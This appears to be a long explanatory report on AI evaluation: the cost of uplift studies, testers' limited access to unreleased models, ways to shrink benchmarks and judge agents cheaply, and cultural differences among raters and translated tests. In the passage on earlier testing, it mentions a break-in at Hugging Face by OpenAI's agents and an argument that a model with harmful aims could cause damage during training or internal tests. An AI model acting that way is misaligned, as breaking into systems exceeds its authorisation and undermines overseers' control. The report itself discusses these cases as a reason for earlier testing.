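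METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared the two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without one.

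These studies need many participants because people work at different speeds. Suppose participants' working times vary as much as those of METR's paid professionals, and each person does one task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-fold speed-up, a study would need about 28 people in each of two groups. To detect a 1.25-fold speed-up, which would still matter a great deal to an employer, it would need about 190 in each. If the task took eight hours, the larger study would use more than 3,000 hours of skilled work, about as much as Chan's baselines.

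Researchers must also find these people, arrange their sessions and grade the results. An uplift study on the development of biological weapons took months, and a developer deciding whether to release a model rarely waits that long. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, then by the end of a six-month study, new models can handle tasks about three times as long as the tested model can.

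The results can also become outdated in other ways. METR's first uplift study, in 2025, found no significant gain in software developers' productivity. By early 2026, METR thought that method was less reliable and was considering surveys and records of ordinary work instead. Surveys are faster, but they measure how much people believe AI helps them.

### What money cannot buy

An evaluator with more money could hire more experts and run larger studies. But before a model is released, only the developer can give access to it, and the developer decides how long that access lasts.

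Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. That is less than the one to two weeks METR needs for a time-horizon evaluation. Testers often also share a single connection to the model, and its use is capped. Suppose the cap is one million tokens a minute. A thousand agent runs of 3.5 million tokens each, the length used in the earlier cost example, would take 58 hours even if no other tester used the connection. An evaluator with three days must then choose between fewer tasks, fewer repetitions and shorter runs, each of which makes the result less informative.

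Chan, who has since left METR, told Axios that developers give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short testing windows and limited connections to that dependence. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a tester that publishes unwelcome findings may worry that it won't be invited back. An evaluator can raise money from donors or governments instead of developers, but that funding doesn't give it the right to test an unreleased model.

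Security tests can also be expensive because some need software flaws that have not been published. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Published flaws are less useful because a model may have read about them in training. Canal said that EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished flaws on a market where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading developer dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws. That would avoid the purchase cost, but the model's ability to attack software would then be tested on systems that other people are using.

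Developers have sometimes given outsiders much more than capped access to a model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5, for which OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Outsiders cannot buy this kind of information or work it out from test scores, so they have to take the developer's word for it.

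For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it contained.

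Outside testing can be independent only if the developer and the tester agree, before there are any findings, on the length of access, the usage limits and the tester's right to publish. Regulators could also require developers to give access, so that it no longer depends on goodwill. Testing may also have to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests. Testing during training would give outsiders more time, but it would require access to unfinished models, which developers have even more reason to keep to themselves.

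## Can evaluation be made cheaper?

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks, stopping runs early, reusing other people's results, or replacing people with models. How much they can save depends on what they want to know. Ranking models takes far fewer tasks than measuring how good each one is.

### Why a few questions can rank many models

Suppose three models answer ten questions and get 9, 7 and 6 right, including four that all three get right. Without those four, they score 5, 3 and 2 out of 6. The ranking is the same at 60% of the cost, but the scores fall from 90%, 70% and 60% to 83%, 50% and 33%. A question that every model passes adds one point to every total, and a question that every model fails adds none, so neither affects the ranking.

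Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, extends this idea to questions that only some models pass. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. An ambiguous question usually has low discrimination, because strong and weak models do about equally well on it. Evaluators estimate these values from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

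METR's time-horizon curve has the same form as an item response model, in which ability is the logarithm of the horizon, difficulty is the logarithm of the task's length, and discrimination is β. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate how difficult METR's tasks are for AI.

The table compares a model of ability 0 with a model of ability 1 on three questions, each with a discrimination of 1.

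| Question | Difficulty | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| Hard | 6 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |

An evaluator needs about 31 questions of medium difficulty, or about 2,000 easy ones, for the expected gap between the two models to reach two standard errors. Evaluators can therefore make a large benchmark full of easy questions much smaller and still rank the models correctly.

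Between 2022 and 2024, researchers made very large savings in this way on fixed sets of short questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HELM gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Flash-HELM, a procedure based on this finding, tested every model with little computing at first and used more only on the leading ones. tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to estimate scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,000 questions, from only 100 of them. Its error was about 2%, whereas a random sample of 100 would typically miss by about 4 percentage points. Anchor Points needed as few as 1 to 30 examples to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, an older language test.

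### Why agents allow smaller savings

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because most have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. An agent's result on one task is also a poor predictor of its result on another. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) compared pairs of tasks by which agents passed them. On a scale where 1 means that exactly the same agents passed both tasks, the average for each of eight benchmarks was between 0.03 and 0.30. A new scaffold can also change which tasks are hard for an agent.

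Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks with a past success rate between 30% and 70%. In item response theory, a task gives a²p(1 − p) of information about ability, where p is the probability of success and a is how sharply the task separates stronger from weaker agents. This is greatest when p is 50% and falls to half its maximum at about 15% and 85%. The data came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents attempted each of 89 tasks five times, and from seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

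On seven of the eight benchmarks, the filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The Hugging Face overview reports a slightly larger reduction, by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method failed on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, because only four of its 65 tasks were of medium difficulty.

Ndzomga checked whether the rankings would hold for new scaffolds by choosing the tasks using every scaffold except one, then testing the agents that used the remaining one. The correlation between the shortened and full rankings averaged 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Predictions of the full score were much less reliable. With the best selection method for each benchmark, they explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but 65% when he left out a whole scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, they were worse than guessing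 the average score for every agent.

A random subset of the same size can also work, but the result depends on which tasks are drawn. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 across random subsets and fell to 0.54 for the worst one. Choosing the hardest tasks did worse on average than random selection, because a task that every agent fails doesn't distinguish between them.

Before evaluators can use the filter on a new benchmark, they need to run about five to ten agents on the full set to find out which tasks are of medium difficulty, and about 15 for a stable selection. When a much better generation of models arrives, those tasks become easy, and evaluators have to run the full benchmark again to select new ones.

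*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the tasks but shortens the runs. In one example, an agent must fix a function that returns file paths with the wrong kind of slash. The agent makes the correct one-line change at step 23, then tests it for another 22 steps. Stopping at step 23 would give the same result in about half the steps.

Their software uses two small classifiers trained on finished runs by other agents. After each step, one estimates the chance of success and the other the chance of failure, using signs such as repeated edits, error messages and test results. If either estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted result.

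On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, a threshold of 95% stopped about 35% of runs early, and 95% of the predictions for those runs were right. The agents took 26% fewer steps and read 33% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens was larger because the last steps of a run have the longest history to reread. Scores moved by 1.1 percentage points on average. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps but moved scores by 4.1 points.

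New scaffolds also caused problems on TerminalBench, where the software saved 25% of steps when the classifiers hadn't seen the model before, but only 18% when they hadn't seen the scaffold. With new scaffolds, just 69% of its predictions of success were correct, so Shi and colleagues ranked the agents on TerminalBench using predictions of failure alone. Any mistake then counts a success as a failure. In the test with new models, these mistakes lowered scores by 2 points on average, but two of the three leading agents, all three built on Claude Opus 4.5, lost 3.6 and 4.6 points. A strong new agent may be especially likely to be misjudged this way, because it can recover from positions in which older agents failed. Shi and colleagues recommend their method for repeated tests during development and full runs for published scores.

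An evaluator could combine the two methods. Removing 58% of tasks, Ndzomga's median cut, and 26% of the steps in the rest would leave about 31% of the original steps. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the remaining tasks would be those of middling difficulty, whose outcomes are the least predictable.

### Choosing one agent on a budget

A company buying an agent needs one good agent that it can afford to run, not a complete ranking. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) studied this choice in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, using records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their main example is a set of 34 runs that cost about $5,400 in total. Each run tested one combination of model, scaffold and settings on the same 48 software-repair tasks.

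They first asked which differences between agents were larger than chance would explain. When two agents face the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ help to separate them. Suppose there are m such tasks and the same agent wins all of them. If the agents were equally good, a split this one-sided would have a probability of

2 × (1/2)^m

If two agents are equally good, the chance that one of them wins every task on which their results differ is 6.3% with five such tasks and 3.1% with six, so a result can be significant at the usual 5% level only if they differ on at least six. On 48 tasks, the gap must therefore be at least 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points, to be significant. In practice each agent wins some of the tasks, and the true gap must be about 21 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

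The best agent cost $171 to run on the 48 tasks. Another cost $34 and scored 14.6 points lower. A real difference of that size would matter to most buyers, but 48 tasks are too few to show whether the agents differ in accuracy, or whether the expensive one is worth five times the price.

Srinivasan and Menzies then compared ways of spending a limited evaluation budget. The most successful was successive halving, an older method that spends the same amount testing each remaining candidate on tasks, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats. It reached their target for $354, 6.6% of the cost of testing everything.

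That target is fairly lenient, because the method only has to choose, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent that the test cannot distinguish from the best affordable one. The $34 agent would therefore count as a successful choice. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the highest-scoring affordable agent in about 60% of cases, and its choices scored 1.4 points below the best on average. The 6.6% figure also depends on evaluators knowing what each task will cost before they run it, which they usually don't. Without this assumption, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied on all seven. With a very small budget, it can also drop an expensive agent before running it on any task.

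The study also found that middling tasks can underestimate running costs. Tasks that fewer than 30% of runs passed cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for middling ones. An evaluator who applied the middling figure to all 48 tasks would expect to pay about $124, but the full set cost about $159 on average. In the researchers' simulations, selecting tasks by their true success rates understated the full cost by 20.4%. A more realistic version, which estimated success rates from a random sample of attempts and also ran some harder tasks, understated it by only about 3%. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating costs from a separate random sample. A buyer's own backlog will include hard tasks, and the buyer pays for attempts at those even when the agent fails.

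Published costs can also be wrong. Most of the leaderboard's figures matched the researchers' reconstruction, but one run listed at $489 had cost about $42, apparently because cached tokens were counted twice.

### What a ranking leaves out

A shortened benchmark can preserve a ranking and still lose information that matters more than the ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 are easy, 40 are of medium difficulty and 30 are hard. Two agents pass all the easy tasks and 24 of the medium ones, but one also passes 21 hard tasks while the other passes none. Their full scores are 75% and 54%, yet both would score 60% on a shortened version with only the medium tasks. Such a pair seems unlikely from past results, since agents that pass many hard tasks usually do better on medium ones too, but a new kind of agent may not fit that pattern.

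Evaluators also need hard tasks to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find such a limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit from the results. It relied partly on trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A small set of hard tasks was the right choice for METR's purpose, although it would have been one of the worst for ranking agents. However, METR did not have enough tasks that were hard enough.

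Smaller tests are more likely to miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice on 1% of questions, a test of 1,000 questions should turn up about ten cases, but a random sample of 100 questions will contain none about 37% of the time. Selecting questions by difficulty makes this worse, because it removes those that nearly every model passes. These questions do little to rank models, but a model that fails one may be failing at something users take for granted. Even the full benchmark is far too small to reveal failures that occur once in a million uses.

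Shrinking a benchmark can also remove the questions that concern small groups of users. Suppose 2% of a 14,000-question benchmark concerns one group, such as speakers of a particular language. That is 280 questions, enough to measure a score of 60% with a standard error of about 3 points. A random subset of 100 would contain two such questions on average, and none about 13% of the time. If every model does badly in that language, a filter that keeps only questions of middling difficulty will discard the group's questions as too hard. An evaluator can avoid this by reserving a minimum number of questions for each group, though this reduces the saving.

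### Reusing results and replacing people

Reusing a complete set of results avoids all of these losses. A developer, a university group and an outside auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because the first published only an average score. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project offers a shared format for detailed results, along with software that checks the files and converts the output of several popular evaluation tools into that format. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which promotes the project, argues that using each result on the expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined.

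That is probably too optimistic, since using a result twice halves its cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much or more. But a second user of a full log also gets the absolute score, the rare failures and the answers for small groups. Detailed logs make other savings possible. Ndzomga could choose tasks only because two leaderboards published results for every agent on every task, and Shi and colleagues trained their classifiers on more than 21,000 public runs. The main limitation is that a log covers one version of a model with one scaffold and one group of settings, so somebody still has to pay for the first test of each new model.

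Another way to save money is to replace human raters with automated judges. PaperBench has about 416 grading criteria per paper, so a person who spent one minute on each would take about seven hours. At the prices given earlier, the cheaper judge model costs about as much as a person working at that speed for $10 an hour. The stronger judge costs as much as one paid $120 an hour, which may be what a specialist charges. The cheaper judge is a clear saving if its verdicts are good enough.

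Checking the judge uses up part of the saving. An evaluator can have a judge score all the answers and people score a random sample, then correct the judge's average by the average difference between the human and judge scores on that sample. Suppose the true score is 60%, the judge agrees with people on 85% of answers, and its errors are equally common in both directions. With 400 human verdicts, the corrected score is about as precise as one based on 640 human verdicts alone, so the judge saves a little over a third of the human work. If it agrees with people on only 75% of answers, this method saves nothing. An evaluator who skips the correction saves much more but has to trust that the judge's errors cancel out. How well they cancel out may vary by language, so a correction based on English answers may be wrong for answers in other languages.

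Models cannot yet replace the experts who design evaluations. When METR had models design evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The test covered only complete designs, so models might still help with smaller jobs, such as finding errors in a task's instructions. The article in Newsroom America suggests why design may lag behind programming. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and is harder to use when a program cannot check success.

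## Do raters from different cultures judge the same output differently?

People in different countries rate the same text differently on average, but these gaps are usually much smaller than the differences between people in the same country. The largest gap comes from a study with only six raters.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study, but it used online comments, not model outputs. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English comments on a five-point scale that started at zero for "not offensive at all". The researchers picked half of the 4,554 comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, and another 40% because they mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion. At least three people in every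 region rated each comment.

Ratings averaged 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Twenty-five of the 28 pairs of regions differed by more than chance would explain. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2, and China averaged below 0.6. The widest regional gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.29 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small.

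The result for China is the least certain because two thirds of its 176 raters were between 30 and 50, an unusual mix of ages. The regional differences remained when the researchers excluded China, and also when they adjusted for age, gender and self-reported social status.

To separate differences between countries from differences within them, Davani and colleagues used a multilevel model, which splits each rating into parts:

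rating = overall average + comment + region + country + rater + remainder

A person's general tendency to rate high or low compared with others in the same country accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings. Country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%, so individual differences explained about eleven times as much of the variance as country and region together.

The participants also answered a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly explained the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The effect for Purity was 0.05 points. Davani and colleagues conclude that a person's own concerns matter more than the average in their country, but the evidence for this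 is weak. The country-level effect of Care was larger, at 0.27 points, and narrowly missed statistical significance in a sample of only 21 countries.

### How researchers measure agreement

Two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree about which texts are bad. Researchers therefore also measure agreement text by text, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often pairs of raters disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Suppose two raters judge ten replies. Both call seven safe, both call one unsafe, and they split on the other two, so Dₒ is 20%. Between them they have given 16 "safe" verdicts and 4 "unsafe" ones. If somebody put all 20 verdicts in a bag and drew two, the chance of drawing one of each would be

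2 × (16/20) × (4/19) = 33.7%

Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.337, or 0.41. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the same raters had agreed on four safe replies and four unsafe ones, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but alpha would have been 0.62. Alpha is lower when one verdict is rare, because raters who nearly always say "safe" often agree by chance.

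In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) calculated alpha for pairs of raters in the same group, and a similar measure for pairs with one rater from the group and one from outside it. If the first figure is clearly higher, people in the group share a view that outsiders don't. To check that a difference isn't due to chance, they randomly shuffled the raters' personal details many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a result as extreme as the real one. The table shows their results for the comments that Davani and colleagues collected, with each rating reduced to offensive or not.

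| Region | Agreement within region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

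In six of the eight regions, raters agreed with each other significantly more than with raters from other regions. Agreement was low both within and between regions, with all figures close to 0.1, partly because so many of the comments were chosen to be contentious. Raters in the Sinosphere agreed no more with each other than with the rest of the world, so the region may not be a meaningful group for this question.

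A single agreement figure also doesn't show how much raters' agreement varies from text to text. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much human raters agreed on them, and the share with low consensus ranged from 3% to 50%.

### Ratings of what models write

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. A separate group of 123 Americans all judged a second set of 350 conversations. Most rating projects use only three to five people per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

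Aroyo and colleagues focus on the American set, which shows how much raters within one country can disagree. The majority of ordinary raters disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the expert had said "unsafe" and the majority "safe". Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White men agreed with each other 1.26 times as much as with other raters, a ratio as high as those for most world regions in the table. This was the only ratio in this dataset that remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested, but the analysis included only nine White men.

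In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar report a much larger gap between countries. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short exchanges from DiaSafety, an older dataset that the researchers treat as reflecting Western judgments. Under the new labels, 88% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 46% under the original ones. In a category for biased opinions, the figures were 99% and 44%.

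Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers counted a reply as unsafe if at least three of the six raters did, so every tie counted as unsafe. In two categories that together contain half of the exchanges, automatic classifiers had produced the original labels, and people had checked only a sample. The six volunteers also did not divide by country. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to alpha, agreement was 0.19 among the Nigerians, 0.42 among the Indians and 0.32 among all six. Nine of the 15 pairs of raters combine a Nigerian and an Indian, so the overall figure implies agreement of about 0.33 between the countries, slightly above the average within them. The gap in the biased-opinion category is too large to dismiss, but three people cannot represent India or Nigeria, and four of the six lived abroad.

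For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated their replies. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Such shifts can happen without any cultural difference, because rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied a great deal. Participants also chose their own topics, so people in different regions were rating different outputs. Even when people asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, their preferences differed from person to person. Among Americans, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite of the four or so they saw.

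Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested better whether countries differ, because people in every country judged the same replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, two replies leaned towards opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's default answer. For example, one reply to a grieving person might offer the support of their faith, while another might remind them that healing takes time. The values came from two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from worldwide surveys. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the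 other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression.

In all five countries the average preference was close to the balanced reply, though many people leaned each way. The countries did not differ significantly on either scale. With an average of 3,000 people per country, the study would probably have detected a large national difference. But it probably overstates the spread within countries, because each person answered only about seven requests per scale. With so few requests, someone who chose at random among the three prepared replies would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale.

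A study that collects ratings of ordinary model outputs could find agreement across cultures simply because the outputs are so alike. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 models, whose English replies leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expression values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to the same request independently, on average only 15% of these sets contained a traditional reply. When the researchers asked one model for four replies with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so others can use the dataset to study where raters disagree.

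Raters can also favour work from their own culture but favour polished writing more strongly. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), raters chose among morals for a story. When people had written all the options, raters favoured those from their own cultural background, but in every condition they preferred morals written by a model to those written by people.

### Why raters disagree

Raters who understand both the text and the question can still disagree because they hold different values. Someone who cares strongly about Purity may object to a crude joke that another person finds harmless. More training won't settle such a disagreement unless it specifies which values to apply.

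A rater may instead lack the knowledge to interpret a text or image. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) cites a study in which the same gesture signalled patience in Egypt, something positive in Greece and confrontation in Italy. It also describes raters who marked friendly phrases in African American English as hateful because they didn't know the dialect. Local raters are more likely to get such meanings right, but they don't always agree with each other. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated how well AI-made stories fitted their culture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hausa raters reached 0.81 and Xichangana raters only 0.33.

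Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Davani and colleagues gave a random half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive". A statistic comparing variation between regions with variation within them was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, so different understandings of the term explain only a modest part of the regional differences.

The instructions may explain more of the result from Nigeria and India. The guidelines counted a reply as unsafe if it agreed with a toxic message, and the raters often treated a failure to object as agreement, so they marked polite replies as unsafe because the bot hadn't challenged the user's prejudice. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures prefer confronting bad behaviour to responding tactfully, which would be a difference in values. The study can't separate the two explanations because nobody gave the original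 raters the new instructions.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, has local raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, with written standards for borderline cases. This reduces confusion between the two, since a rater can record that a reply is rude but harmless. However, raters judge safety by the laws and social norms of their own country, so two raters from different countries may label the same reply differently and both be right.

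Carelessness is the easiest cause to reduce. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 American raters for signs of low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Davani and colleagues excluded anyone who found any of five harmless comments offensive, such as "Ditto to everything said here." Careless raters lower agreement everywhere and can create false differences between countries. A rater who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 4 averages 2, while the regional averages were around 1. If the share of such raters were ten percentage points higher in one country than in another, that country's average would rise by about 0.1, a quarter of the widest regional gap.

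These filters make mistakes too. A rater who sincerely considers every conversation safe looks the same as one who isn't reading, and a rater may fail a test comment because of poor English rather than inattention.

### Which differences remain

Country is only a rough stand-in for culture. Davani and colleagues placed Singapore in the same region as India, and they acknowledge that India itself has many subcultures. Their national samples also differed in age, with 74% of raters in Ghana between 18 and 30, compared with 13% in Japan.

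Online raters aren't typical of their countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers from an online work platform, and their participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Fluent English speakers who do paid tasks online may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are, in which case such studies understate national differences. But Zhang and colleagues used matched samples and local languages and found very little difference between countries. Because the two studies asked about different things, it isn't clear whether samples like Kirk and colleagues' understate or overstate national differences.

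Knowing raters' backgrounds makes their judgments only slightly easier to predict. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed several sets of safety ratings and found that cultural background helps to predict them, but demographic characteristics reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5.25% on average.

The strongest evidence for a lasting difference between countries concerns offensiveness, where the gap is small but remained after every check that Davani and colleagues made. For everyday advice, broad values seem to differ far more within countries than between them. Nigerian and Indian raters may be stricter about replies that leave prejudice unchallenged or offer medical advice, but only a much larger study could establish this. Local raters matter most where the answer depends on local law, customs or meanings.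 This evidence comes mainly from contested material, and raters would presumably disagree much less about whether a model had read a train timetable correctly.

Even a small national difference can affect an evaluation, because evaluators usually average many ratings. Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variance in ratings to individual differences and 3.6% to national and regional ones. Averaging 100 raters from one country shrinks the individual part to about 0.4% but leaves the national and regional part at 3.6%. The two parts are equal with about eleven raters. Beyond that number, adding people from another country reduces the error more than adding people from the same one.

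Small gaps in ratings also have larger effects when a score has a cut-off. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and one region's raters place 16% of outputs above the cut-off for offensiveness. Raters who are stricter by 0.29 standard deviations, the widest regional gap in the study, would place about 24% above it.

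## Do translated tests and automated judges carry cultural bias?

Translated tests and automated judges both carry cultural bias. A translated test keeps the topics its original writers chose, so a test in Hindi can measure a model's knowledge of the United States. Automated judges give the same content higher scores in some languages than in others, and they miss many cultural mistakes that local readers notice.

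### What translated questions measure

MMLU is an English multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions across 57 subjects. Developers often machine-translate it to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 people review 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required cultural knowledge, geographic knowledge or familiarity with a dialect. A question that required any of these counted as culturally sensitive.

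About 28% of the questions required culturally specific knowledge. One was about voting behaviour in the United States, and another was about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American expression for a small family firm. The share was 68% in the humanities but only 3% in science, engineering and mathematics.

Of the questions with a cultural label, 86.5% required knowledge of Western culture, 4% of South Asian culture and 3.1% of East Asian culture. About three quarters of the Western questions concerned the United States. Of the geographic labels, 85% were for North America or Europe. The paper's introduction describes the whole 28% as Western-centric, but these figures suggest a share closer to 24%.

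Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on all the marked questions, on only the culturally sensitive ones, and on the rest. They report that rankings shifted from the overall ranking by an average of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others. These figures appear to be totals for all 14 models in a language, because no model moved more than three places in any of the human-translated languages. If so, the average model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on the others. Qwen 2.5 7B fell furthest, dropping three places in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

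Culture doesn't explain all of these changes in ranking. The sensitive questions make up only 28% of the set, so chance alone would make their ranking differ more from the overall one. They also include far more history and law than mathematics, so a model that is good at the humanities will rank higher on them regardless of what it knows about particular cultures. The shifts are still large enough to justify the researchers' advice to report the two scores separately.

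A translated question can fail because the translation is wrong or because the question doesn't matter to the people who will use the model. A word-for-word translation of "Mom & Pop" may make readers think the question is about somebody's parents. A better translation fixes that, but it doesn't make a question about American voters useful to a Kenyan election office that wants to know whether a model understands voting in Kenya.

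Translation problems are common. Singh and colleagues translated MMLU into 41 languages with Google Translate and asked people to correct samples. Professionals edited 38.5% of the questions they were given in each language, and volunteers edited 17.7%. The volunteers probably had less time, so the translations into their languages were not necessarily better. Not every edit corrected a serious error.

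Even a perfectly translated test can rank the wrong model first if some of its questions are irrelevant to the user. Suppose a test has 72 culturally neutral questions and 28 about the United States. Model A gets 60 of the neutral questions and 26 of the American ones right, for a total of 86. Model B gets 64 and 18 right, for a total of 82. Model B is still the better choice for anyone who doesn't need to know about the United States.

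Scoring the neutral questions separately would reveal this. It wouldn't show whether either model can answer questions about Kenya, because Global MMLU labels existing questions without adding new ones about other places. Testing that requires questions written by someone who knows the country.

### Comparing free text without translating it

In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid translated test questions by having models write freely. They ask in 13 languages for about 50 words on, for example, a person from China having dinner, using wording that native speakers checked. GPT-4o-mini then picks out the foods in each text, and software looks them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item the same identifier in every language. Peking duck has one identifier in both English and Chinese, so the researchers can compare the texts without translating them.

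They measure how specific the items are, how many different ones appear, and what share of them come from the country in the request. They also measure how much the texts in two languages overlap:

overlap = items in both languages / items in either language

If the English texts mention three books and the German texts mention three, with two in common, the overlap is two out of four different books, or 0.5. Across seven models, the average overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.21, so what users read about a country depends heavily on the language in which they ask. That isn't always a fault, since a text about dinner, for example, could reasonably describe many different meals.

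Low variety is easier to criticise. In one case, the book was *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 English texts about an American reading a favourite book. Requests in a country's own language produced slightly more variety, with an average of 26.5 different items compared with 23.6 in other languages, though there were many exceptions.

The method works only where models write well enough to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues dropped Hausa and Yoruba because the open models' texts in those languages were often unrelated to the request. Counting items also doesn't measure whether they suit the scene. A text that puts a wedding dish in an ordinary breakfast would get full marks for naming a specific local food.

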